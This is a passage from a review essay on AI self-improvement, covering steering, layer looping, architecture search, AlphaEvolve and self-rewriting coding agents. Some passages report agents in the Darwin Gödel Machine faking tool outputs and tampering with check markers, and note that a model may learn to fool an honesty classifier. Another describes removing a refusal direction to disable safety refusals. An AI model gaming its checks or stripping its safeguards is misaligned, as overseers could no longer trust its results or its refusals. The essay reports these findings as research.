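Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, tested an even simpler change. They left all the weights alone and trained one list of numbers per layer, which they added unchanged to the model's internal activity for every input. Averaged over 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method whose effect can vary with the input, reached 74.5%. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, LoRA trained about 9.2 million numbers and the simpler method about 40,000.

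A constant push cannot contain much new knowledge, so Gröger and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the ability and the push only brought it out. They tested this on copies of OLMo 2 7B saved at different points in its original training. Once the model had trained on 9 billion words and word fragments, the push raised accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86%. On science questions and other harder tasks, neither the push nor LoRA did better than always giving the most common answer until the model had trained on about 105 billion. The ability had to form through ordinary gradient training before a small change could bring it out.

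This limits what we can conclude about self-improvement from the random-edit results. Many of the gains are large, though the argument's third premise predicts small ones. They also accumulate, since each round of evolution strategies starts from the result of the last. But they come mostly from better use of abilities the model already had, and the gains from Gan and Isola's method levelled off as they added more guesses. None of these experimenters used the improved model to find the next improvement.

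### Merging models and repeating layers

Trained weights can be changed by averaging them across models, which involves neither random noise nor gradient steps. In 2022, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of several models that had been fine-tuned in different ways from the same trained network. The averaged model was often more accurate than the best single model and took no more compute to run.

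Merging can also combine skills. Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI used an evolutionary search to decide how to mix one Japanese language model with two that were good at mathematics. On mathematics problems in Japanese, the three originals scored 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0%, and the best mixture scored 55.2%. The search used only a test score, so nobody had to know where in the weights Japanese or algebra was. But gradient training had already produced both skills, which probably explains why this merger worked so much better than averaging randomly edited copies of one model.

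In *LLM Neuroanatomy*, Ng (2026) describes how he reached the top of a public ranking of open models without changing any weights. He ran a block of seven middle layers in Qwen2-72B twice. His shorter account, *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (2026), says that repeating one layer did nothing and repeating too many made the model worse. Ng suspects that training forms groups of layers that work as a unit. That is a reasonable guess, but he made it after finding by trial which blocks worked.

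Later attempts produced smaller gains. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, found that simply repeating layers usually does harm. Each layer adds a correction to a running result, so a second full pass can push that result beyond what the later layers learned to handle. They therefore applied only a fraction of the correction on each pass, such as half when making two passes. This raised Qwen3-4B's score on one test of general knowledge by 2.64 points and gave gains of one or two points in other models. The effect depended on how many layers were looped. In a smaller model, looping four layers raised the average score by 0.55 points, looping six lowered it by 0.82, and looping all 28 lowered it by 27.73.

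A little theory did help here, by explaining why plain repetition failed and suggesting a fix. Other researchers have found gains of a similar size. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports modest but consistent improvements from blending the results of repeated passes. *Evolving Loop Programs* (2026) reports that an automated search for good ways to repeat layers raised Qwen3-4B's reasoning score by 1.67 points, though unevenly across tests.

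These studies mostly compare a looped model with the same model before looping. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) made a stricter comparison in *There Is No Free Loop* by fine-tuning pairs of models on the same data in the same order, one with repeated layers and one without. Repeating layers raised the average mathematics score of a model with 0.8 billion weights from 44.2% to 48.3%. It made no significant difference to models with 4 billion and 9 billion weights, although harder tests left those models plenty of room to improve.

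The small model gained more from a much simpler change, which made it stop reasoning and answer shortly before it reached the length limit. Without this rule, it often hit the limit before giving an answer. The rule raised the score of the version without repeated layers from 44% to 54%. When both versions used the rule and the same amount of computation, the version with repeated layers still led by 2.5 points.

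### Changing a model along a direction that researchers have identified

Steering is the most direct way to change a model using interpretability. Researchers find a pattern in the model's internal activity that seems to represent a behaviour, and add that pattern while the model runs. They usually find it by subtracting the activity recorded in one case from that in another, as Lindsey did with capital letters.

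Gröger and colleagues compared patterns that researchers had extracted in this way with the constant push trained by gradient. Both change the model at the same place, so the comparison mainly tests the methods for finding the right direction. Over nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language or copying the input, the trained push scored 0.68 for following the intended behaviour, while the best of three extraction methods scored 0.17. On AxBench, a public test of steering, the trained push scored 0.87 and a standard extracted pattern scored 0.21. When Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues introduced AxBench in 2025, they found that telling the model what to do worked better than every steering method they tried, and that features from sparse autoencoders did poorly.

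Extracted directions work very well for some behaviours. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found one direction in each of 13 chat models that largely controlled whether the model refused harmful requests. Removing that direction from the weights made the models stop refusing and left most of their other abilities intact. Here, understanding clearly led to a precise edit. But the edit switched off a behaviour that developers had added near the end of training, and nobody has found a comparable direction for being better at mathematics or science.

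Editing facts is a more demanding test of whether knowing where something is in a model helps. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues found that certain middle layers matter most when a model recalls a fact. They scrambled the model's activity for the subject of a sentence, such as the Eiffel Tower, then restored one part at a time to see which brought back the right answer. They then calculated a small change to the weights in one of these middle layers that made the model respond as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, even when the sentence was worded differently from the one used for the edit.

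The edit worked, but the explanation for its success was doubtful. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) edited many facts at many different layers and found that the layers where a fact seemed to be stored were no better to edit than others. The calculation that changed the weights was useful even without knowing the fact's location. Editing one fact also often fails to update others that follow from it. Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) tested this with questions about the consequences of an edit and found that putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights.

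Internal features can also guide training. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code may begin to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. To prevent this, Helena Casademunt and colleagues (2025) looked for internal directions associated with the unwanted behaviour and blocked them during fine-tuning. This cut malicious answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the coding task. The training data contained no examples showing that such answers were unwanted, so the gradient alone would not have trained the model to avoid them.

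*Features as Rewards* (2026), by Aaditya Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, trained small classifiers to estimate from a model's internal activity whether it was making something up, then used those estimates as a reward in reinforcement learning. Google's Gemma 3 12B became 58% less likely to invent facts, with no loss on standard tests. Gradient descent still made all the changes to the weights, while interpretability provided a score for something that is otherwise hard to check. A model trained this way may learn to fool the classifier instead of becoming more honest.

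### Architectures that grew out of mechanistic findings

Understanding how a network works may help more with designing the next one than with editing the current one. The best-known example concerns how models recall earlier text. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described induction heads, parts of a network that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it last time. Attention makes this kind of recall easy because it lets a language model look back at every earlier word. State-space models need less compute for long texts, but recall is harder for them because they compress everything they have read into a summary of fixed size.

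Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used this finding to diagnose why state-space models were worse at language. The models failed simple recall exercises, so the team designed a layer called H3 that could pass them. They then compared models of about 125 million weights on ordinary text using perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. An earlier state-space model scored 24.9, H3 scored 21.0, and a model that used only attention scored 20.6. Replacing two of the H3 layers with attention lowered the score to 19.6, better than attention alone.

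This is good evidence that a mechanistic finding can lead to a better architecture. But simple alternatives can get most of the same benefit, since another state-space design with two attention layers scored 19.8 without the new layer. In 2023, Simran Arora, Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues traced 82% of the remaining gap between attention and a related family of architectures that use less compute to recall. Designers then knew which weakness to work on, but they still had to train each candidate to see whether it helped.

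Many models direct a large share of their attention to the first word of a text, whatever it is. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues (2023) explained that the attention weights have to add up to one, so when nothing in the text is useful to a part of the network, the weight still has to go somewhere harmless. This also explained why models broke down on long texts when developers discarded the earliest words to save memory. Keeping just the first four let models process millions of words and word fragments without breaking down.

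In 2025, a team working on Alibaba's Qwen models added a gate that lets each part of the attention mechanism reduce its own output. The share of attention going to the first word fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the models improved by up to two points on a broad test of knowledge. Understanding played a limited part in the discovery, because the team compared about 30 variants and picked the gate that worked best before investigating why it worked. Alibaba has since used the design in released models.

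Mechanistic studies of new architectures continue to produce design advice. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines models trained from the start to repeat layers. In many of them, each repeated layer settled into doing the same thing on every pass, and the researchers found which design choices made this more stable. It is too early to say whether developers who follow this advice will build better models than they would have found by trying variants.

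### Whether better interpretability would speed up AI

On the evidence so far, understanding has played a modest role in making models more capable. Interpretability has contributed to some architectural improvements and has helped researchers remove or measure particular behaviours. But none of the guided edits in these experiments improved general ability nearly as much as reinforcement learning has, and directions found using gradients usually worked better than those researchers identified themselves.

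People who doubt that interpretability will accelerate AI can point to this record. Capabilities have grown through more computing power, better research ideas and more experiments, while making models transparent and modifying them directly has had poor returns. On this view, anyone who expects those returns to improve needs to give a reason.

*AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* describes a hypothetical AI that understands its own network well enough to write out the algorithms inside as ordinary code. The AI could replace parts of the network with that code and then improve the code by reasoning about it, without the expensive training runs that a new model requires. Any part it could not interpret could remain a network. The post therefore argues that AI companies should stop models from examining their own weights. It also repeats an argument by Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher,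 that interpretability findings should stay private once they begin to explain how a model thinks.

AI systems are often better at carrying out huge numbers of small, checkable tasks than at making a single conceptual breakthrough. One argument is that a fully readable network would turn self-improvement into many such small tasks, because thousands of agents could inspect millions of circuits and adjust each one. The poor returns so far may not predict how well this would work. Drugs for narcolepsy improved slowly for decades until researchers found the missing signal, and that slow progress would have been a bad guide to what came after.

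Gradient training already does something very similar to adjusting circuits one by one, so mechanistic understanding would have to offer something the gradient can't, such as a better design that small steps would never reach or a way to pursue goals that nobody can score directly. The work on H3 and on malicious answers suggests that both are possible, but neither line of work has yet produced anything like a rapid series of improvements.

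Rewriting a network as code could in principle reach those better designs, but the code must first be as good as the original network. When Tigges and colleagues replaced neurons with simulations based on their descriptions, they recovered much but not all of the lost performance, and they were not trying to make the model faster. *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* concedes that its weakest assumption may be that the new code would run efficiently enough, since engineers have already optimised chips extremely well for the matrix multiplication that neural networks use.

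## Automated search for architectures, training algorithms and agent code

Rewriting a network as readable code requires understanding its weights, but searching for a better training recipe does not. A researcher or a program starts with a recipe that works, changes something in it, trains a model, scores the model, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. The same loop can improve the code around a model, with a test run in place of training. If self-improvement stalls without mechanistic understanding, this loop should produce small gains and then stop.

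Autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is about as simple as such a loop can be. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an AI agent edits the script that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit only if one measure of performance improves. Only about 20 of roughly 700 edits survived, but each failure took only five minutes of training. Together, the surviving edits cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, or about 0.6% each, and they still worked on a model twice as deep.

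### Architecture search

Researchers were running loops like this years before language models could write useful code. In 2017, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google used one network, called the controller, to write descriptions of other networks, specifying details such as the size of the filters in each layer. A program trained a network from each description and measured its accuracy on images it had not seen. Reinforcement learning then made the controller more likely to propose designs like those that had scored well.

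The controller proposed 12,800 designs for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The best one misclassified 3.65% of the test images, 0.09 percentage points better than the best comparable human design. The search used 800 graphics processors for about four weeks. The same method did better on a language task, lowering perplexity from 66.0 to 62.4.

Later methods needed far less computation, mainly because candidate designs shared weights instead of each training from scratch. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested how much the search strategy contributed to these methods' results. They chose designs at random from the same options as DARTS, a leading method, and used the same weight sharing. Random search reached a perplexity of 55.5 on a language task, against 55.7 for DARTS. On CIFAR-10, its error was 2.85%, against 2.76% for DARTS.

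The guesses were only partly blind, because people had already restricted the options to building blocks that worked well in earlier networks, so even a random combination was likely to be decent. People chose those building blocks from experience with past experiments, which did not require knowing what individual weights do. The restriction also limited the possible gains, because neither method could produce a design outside those options.

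Human researchers' ideas often fail too. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues retested many published changes to the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, using the same code and training set-up. Most made no meaningful difference, and most of those that helped were either minor or had been developed in the codebase used for the retests. One type of layer that helped came from Noam Shazeer, who had compared several variants in 2020 and jokingly credited their success to "divine benevolence". Many leading open models now use one of his variants, so a change can spread through the field before anyone can explain why it works.

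Also in 2021, David So, Quoc Le and colleagues got a larger gain from a search with smaller building blocks. They used an evolutionary search to rearrange the basic mathematical operations inside a Transformer. At about 500 million weights, the resulting design, Primer, needed about a quarter of the training computation to match a standard model. Most of the improvement came from two simple changes, which also worked in other codebases. Nvidia later used one of them, squaring each neuron's output, in its Nemotron-4 models.

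### Learned training algorithms

A search can also change the rule that turns gradients into new weights. In 2023, Xiangning Chen, Quoc Le and colleagues searched through short programs for this. They simplified the best one by hand to get Lion, which moves each weight in a direction set by recent gradients but moves all weights by the same amount. Lion needs less memory than Adam, the usual choice. It cut the computation needed to pretrain some image models by up to a factor of five, though its advantage in language models was smaller.

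In 2025, Junhyuk Oh, David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a machine to discover a reinforcement learning rule. Such a rule determines how an agent should change after it acts and receives a reward, and researchers had always written the main ones by hand. The team used a second neural network that took in an agent's predictions, actions and rewards and produced targets for the agent to learn towards. Many agents learned to play games using these targets. The team then used gradients to adjust the network so that agents learning from it would earn more reward.

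The rule discovered on 57 Atari games outperformed every published human-designed rule on those games. It also worked well on games that were not used to discover it. A rule discovered on 103 environments was better still, so the gains had not levelled off as the researchers added environments. People still chose the games, the agents' architecture and the measure of success, which was reward. The search produced the rule itself, which exists only as the weights of a network, so the team had to study its behaviour afterwards to find out what it did.

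This is strong evidence that a learning algorithm can be improved before anyone understands it. The search wasn't blind, because it used a gradient that showed how each small change to the rule would affect the agents' later performance. The improved agents did not go on to look for a better rule, so the process was not recursive.

By 2026, similar searches had reached the training of language models. Chen and colleagues describe POISE, which discovers new reinforcement learning algorithms for these models, and A-Evolve-Training, which ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion weights over several weeks and four rounds. People set the goal and the range of permitted changes for A-Evolve-Training. Within those limits, it proposed changes to the data and training recipe, launched the training runs and decided what to keep, without human help. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard,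 where the best human entry scored 0.87, and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000.

### AlphaEvolve

Earlier searches mostly combined options that people had specified in advance, whereas a language model can propose any change it can write as code. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that works this way. A person supplies a program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function to score the results. The system then picks earlier programs from a database, prompts Google's Gemini models with them and their scores to produce an edit, runs the edited program and stores it with its score. The Gemini models' weights and the scoring function stay fixed.

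Google used AlphaEvolve on several parts of its own computing systems:

- A kernel is a small program for one heavily used calculation. AlphaEvolve made a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini 23% faster on average, which shortened Gemini's total training time by 1%.
- It sped up the attention calculation in another model by 32%.
- It found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

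The kernel result held on matrix sizes that the search had not used, and the scheduling gain held after Google deployed the new rule.

These improvements to systems that experts had already tuned are valuable but not dramatic. The 23% and 1% figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. To keep making progress, someone has to keep finding new parts of the system to optimise. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say the feedback loops for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve take months.

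Laurynas Tamulevičius of Google has since announced AlphaEvolve's general release on Google Cloud, and engineers have applied it to problems such as computing on encrypted data. People still do a lot of work before the loop can start. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) lists instructions, a starting program and an evaluator among the things a programmer must supply. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would steer it towards valid answers.

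One application used the loop to improve an interpretability tool called a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, for example to detect harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve started from a simple design and closed about half of the gap in test error between a standard probe and the best possible performance. The score the search optimised often rose faster than performance on separate data, so the researchers had to find out why, fix the set-up and rerun the search.

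### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the loop to the agent that makes the changes. It starts with a deliberately simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. A separate language model reads the agent's failed attempts and suggests one improvement. The agent makes that improvement to its own code, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even when it scores lower than its parent.

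The table shows the percentage of tasks agents solved on two tests after 80 rounds. SWE-bench has real problems from software projects, and Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
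| No archive, so the latest agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The agent's score on all 225 Polyglot tasks rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Its new features included a way to edit part of a file without rewriting all of it, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best.

The version in which the starting agent makes every edit is a rare direct test of whether improvements compound. Its SWE-bench score rose by 19 points, with gains that tapered off quickly, while the full system's score rose by 30. The 11-point difference suggests that better agents were also better at improving agents. The difference is unlikely to be luck, because three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of only 2.3 points. But 80 rounds are too few to show whether the advantage would continue.

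The archive mattered even more. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored worse than their parents. A search that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected them and could have become stuck on a peak like those that Hwang and colleagues found in Fisher's model.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested the improved code with other language models and on the other set of tasks.

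| Where the code was developed | Where it was tested | Starting code | Improved code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |
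| Polyglot, o3-mini | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The paper concludes that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench results support this, but the Polyglot gains with the two Claude models amount to about three tasks out of 225, which could easily be chance. The code developed on Polyglot may mostly have fixed difficulties specific to o3-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's jump from 19.0% to 59.5% suggests that the simple starting code had kept a capable model from using abilities it already had.

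Several later systems changed parts of the loop that the Darwin Gödel Machine left fixed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists as a successor, picks agents to modify based on how well their descendants have done. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore still be favoured for modification if its descendants keep improving.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made the improvement procedure editable. Their system added features such as a lasting memory and a record of past performance, then got better at producing agents for reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. When they moved it to a new task, grading olympiad mathematics, it still produced better agents, and nearly all of the benefit came from the improved procedure rather than from the agents it had already made. This is better evidence of compounding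 than a rising score on one test, because what the system had learned about how to improve also worked on a different task. The language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the method of choosing which agents to build on stayed fixed. The team says the results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

The largest jump came from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Mendel Gödel Machine*. They raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion weights, from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the code around the model. The same code with DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9%, leaving seven of the 225 tasks unsolved. The code's contribution to that second score depends on how well DeepSeek-V4-Pro does without it.

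Commercial developers have reported similar transfers. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the company Poetiq automatically built code that raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 78.6% to 90.9% on a programming test, and the same code took GPT 5.5 to 93.9%. In another project, LIFE-HARNESS, researchers developed code around a model with 4 billion weights and found that it also helped 17 other models. They had traced most failures to problems such as badly formatted commands and outdated assumptions about a tool, and comparatively few to poor reasoning. Fixing such problems can help any model that uses the same tools, and developers can find them without looking inside the model.

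### Whether these loops saturate

Critics of such loops can grant all these gains and still predict that each loop will run out. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, give the mathematical version of this objection. If quality V can't exceed 1, and round t gains ηₜ, then the gains can never add up to more than the room that was left at the start:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀.

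An agent that solves 60% of its tasks has 40 percentage points left to gain, so it can't gain a full point per round for more than 40 rounds. The same reasoning applies to any fixed ceiling, such as the best result an agent could reach with a fixed set of possible edits. Gains can stay above some positive minimum indefinitely only if the ceiling keeps rising, and enlarging the set of edits doesn't guarantee that it will.

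The theorem is correct but doesn't establish how high the ceiling is. The ceiling may also be a limit of the test alone, as with the Mendel Gödel Machine, which solves nearly all of the Polyglot benchmark.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also measured how much an agent gains by repeatedly revising its answers to 55 real software problems. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the average gain fell from 9.7 points to 3.6 and then 3.3. With the stronger Claude Sonnet, it fell from 15.6 to 6.8 and then 2.9. Each Sonnet gain was about 0.43 times the previous one. If that continued, all further revisions would add only about two points in total, which would be a stall in the strict sense.

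They warn that the average gain would fall even without a ceiling, because solved problems count as zero further gain and the remaining problems are harder. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of code changed also fell from one update to the next, but they found the same pattern in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools. The experiment concerns an agent revising its answers, not its own code, so it provides little evidence about the Darwin Gödel Machine.

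An AI that can copy itself gets many more attempts at a problem, but this does not necessarily give it new kinds of solution or raise its performance ceiling. Choosing the best answer from several agents only reaches the best agent's ceiling faster. A majority vote can do better if the agents fail on different problems, but in a pool of 30 agents built on Claude models, most failed on the same 23 of the 55 problems.

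Rewriting the code around a model might raise the limit on what it can do, even if its weights stay the same. For example, an agent that writes itself a tool for isolating tests can check fixes it could not check before. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose testing this by holding a model fixed and adding abilities one at a time, such as running tests, searching code, and writing tools that it keeps for later. They would give the agent many tries at each problem and see whether it could solve any that it could not solve at all before. They have not run this experiment.

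The gains from rewriting agent code could mean that the improved agents can solve problems the original never could, but they don't establish this. The improved agents might only be solving on the first try problems that the original could have solved by the fiftieth. Much of the improvement from random weight edits was of this kind, since voting among the unchanged model's answers did about as well.

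If the weights do set a final limit, training can raise it. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a system called SIA that can either rewrite its code or update its weights by reinforcement learning. When SIA classified Chinese legal cases, its score levelled off at 50% with changes to the code alone and rose to 70% when weight training was added. Novikov and colleagues suggest a similar next step for AlphaEvolve, which is to train future models on what the search discovers.

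After SIA's code changes leveled off, more training was enough to restart progress, and nobody had to interpret the weights. If a lack of mechanistic understanding had caused the stall, restarting progress should have required better interpretability. The result is what one would expect if the limit lay in what the model had learned, though one legal task is thin evidence.

The score can also limit how far a system improves. Chen and colleagues find that nearly all the work they surveyed improves a system against a fixed external standard, and they expect such improvement loops to converge. They suggest that mature self-improving systems may consist of a growing set of tested procedures around a model whose underlying ability rises much more slowly.

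Some recent systems try to avoid the limit by improving the score along with what it measures, but a system that can influence its own score can also cheat. Logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine reportedly show agents faking tool outputs and tampering with the markers used to check them. A-Evolve-Training is a more encouraging example. Partway through its run, its internal score reached record highs while its results on the external test did not improve. The system detected this, which was possible only because it had an external result for comparison, and began to treat further rises in the internal score as a warning sign.

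### How blind a language model's proposals are

A language model that proposes a change to a training script was trained on many research papers and a great deal of code, and its context may include the results of every earlier attempt. But it lacks a usable account of its own weights, so its search is blind only if "blind" means anything short of mechanistic understanding.

The language model's knowledge makes a measurable difference. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used small language models whose prompts contained little beyond earlier solutions, and it needed millions of proposals per problem, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. The two systems differ in other ways, but Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time. It did worse without background information about the problem, and worse with only a small language model. If the proposals were random, neither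 change should have mattered.

An agent can also learn a lot from its own failures. To make use of this, Liu and colleagues built a system that shows the agent two related attempts at once, where earlier systems showed one. Suppose one of an agent's 20 components is faulty, and a task that failed because of it used five of them. Editing one of those five at random has a 20% chance of hitting the fault. If a second task failed for the same reason and shares only two components with the first, the chance rises to 50%. Comparing a failed attempt with another agent's success on the same task can similarly narrow the search. Doctors and mechanics often diagnose faults this way without a complete theory of the system.

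Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that lasting self-improvement requires self-knowledge, by which they mean knowledge of one's abilities, of what a task demands and of which ways of learning work. Someone can know they are bad at chess endgames, and practise them, without knowing anything about their neurons. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, tracks its skills and chooses its next goals accordingly. It learned more this way than under a curriculum designed by experts. Liu and van der Schaar criticise most current systems because people fix the learning procedure in advance, and that procedure may stop suiting an agent as it improves. *Hyperagents* is one attempt to remove that limit.

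Not understanding the weights still makes the search less efficient. Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out that a new testing tool might seem useful for a coding agent, but whether it helps depends on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Even a model designing a tool for itself can't reliably predict how it will respond, so it has to build the tool and try it. About half of the new agents in the full SWE-bench run could no longer edit code properly. A mechanistic understanding of the model might have let the system discard many of those changes without testing them.

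That is tolerable when a test takes five minutes, but much more serious when it takes a full training run for a leading model. Testing on small models first only partly helps, because Narang and colleagues found that an improvement in one setting often disappears in another. A better theory of why a change works would help most here, by making it possible to predict which small-scale results will hold at full size.

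Knowledge of the research literature can also narrow a search, because a model may keep proposing variations on published ideas. Running more copies of the same model would produce more of the same kinds of proposals. Chen and colleagues note that some researchers now have several different language models propose changes, to avoid the biases of any one of them. The reinforcement learning rule from Oh and colleagues avoided this problem because the network that produced it had not been trained on research papers.

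## What AI research automation has achieved so far

Human AI researchers can't interpret their models' weights either, yet they have improved those models quickly for more than a decade. This is the strongest counterexample to the argument that self-improvement stalls without mechanistic understanding. How much it shows depends on where the gains came from and whether AI systems can do the work that produced them.

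### How fast training recipes have improved

A better training recipe lets developers train a model to the same level of ability with less computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress by this reduction. The reduction is hard to measure over several years, because a test that was difficult for the models of 2022 is too easy for later ones.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. Models that had taken several tests linked the easy tests to the hard ones. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F and on a number b that stands for the quality of its recipe:

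C = k log F + b.

Ho and colleagues compared Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and estimated that capability rises by k = 0.168 each time compute is multiplied by e (about 2.7). Among leading models, b, the capability reached with a fixed amount of compute, rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^1.77, or about six.

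Leading models gained about 0.55 units a year in total, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better recipes would have brought about 0.3 of that even with no growth in compute. These figures are rough. The yearly saving could range from nothing to fiftyfold, depending on which generation of Llama models k is taken from.

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives algorithms even more credit, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Kaplan has access to data that outsiders lack. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is less than outsiders have typically estimated.

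### Predicting a result without explaining it

Researchers can improve training recipes partly because they can predict how a recipe will perform at full size. They measure performance by pretraining loss, a model's error at predicting text after the first main stage of training. Some of this error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest shrinks by about the same fraction each time compute rises tenfold, a pattern called a scaling law.

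Suppose 1.9 of a model's loss is unavoidable. If a training run with 10^18 operations leaves a loss of 3.9 and one with 10^19 leaves 3.5, the avoidable part has fallen by a fifth, from 2.0 to 1.6. Three more tenfold increases in compute should bring it to 1.6 × 0.8³, or 0.82, so a developer can expect a total loss of about 2.7 from a run with 10^22 operations. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

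A scaling law forecasts what a change will do without explaining why. Such forecasts are part of what mechanistic understanding is supposed to provide. Pharmacologists have no comparable curve, fitted to results in rats, that predicts the size of a drug's effect in people.

The forecast covers only average error, so it doesn't show which abilities a larger model will have. It also excludes the later reinforcement learning stage, where models learn much of what makes them useful.

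A scaling curve can also be wrong. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use extra compute mostly for larger models and less for additional data. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow equally, and demonstrated it with a model called Chinchilla. Later researchers traced the mistake to several causes, including the small size of the original models and a failure to count some of their weights. Researchers found and explained the error through better experiments, without having to interpret a network.

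### A few large ideas and a lot of compute

Overall training efficiency can improve steadily without a steady supply of good ideas. According to an earlier estimate, training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They took a small modern Transformer, undid later inventions one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

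Most of the inventions saved less than half the compute. Combined, they gave a 7.9-fold gain over a well-tuned older network, well below the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate savings, so those savings partly overlapped.

The missing gains seem to come from ideas that help more as training runs get larger. Before the Transformer, the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time and keep a running summary. In these experiments, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high loss, and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute developers used in 2017 and estimate a 77-fold advantage for the Transformer.

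The changes included in the estimate could account for a 3,360-fold improvement by 2023. Switching to the Transformer and correcting the scaling advice together gave a factor of about 1,300, leaving a factor of only 2.6 for all the others. Developers' compute budgets were growing about fourfold a year, so an idea from 2017 became more valuable every year even if nobody improved it.

This weakens the counterexample, because an AI improving itself with a fixed amount of compute could not count on the same growth. But it doesn't support the claim that large gains require understanding, since neither of the two big ideas came from reading a network's weights. Gundlach and colleagues also had to extrapolate a long way from models with under 30 million weights. The period they studied ends before reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length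 before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to those models.

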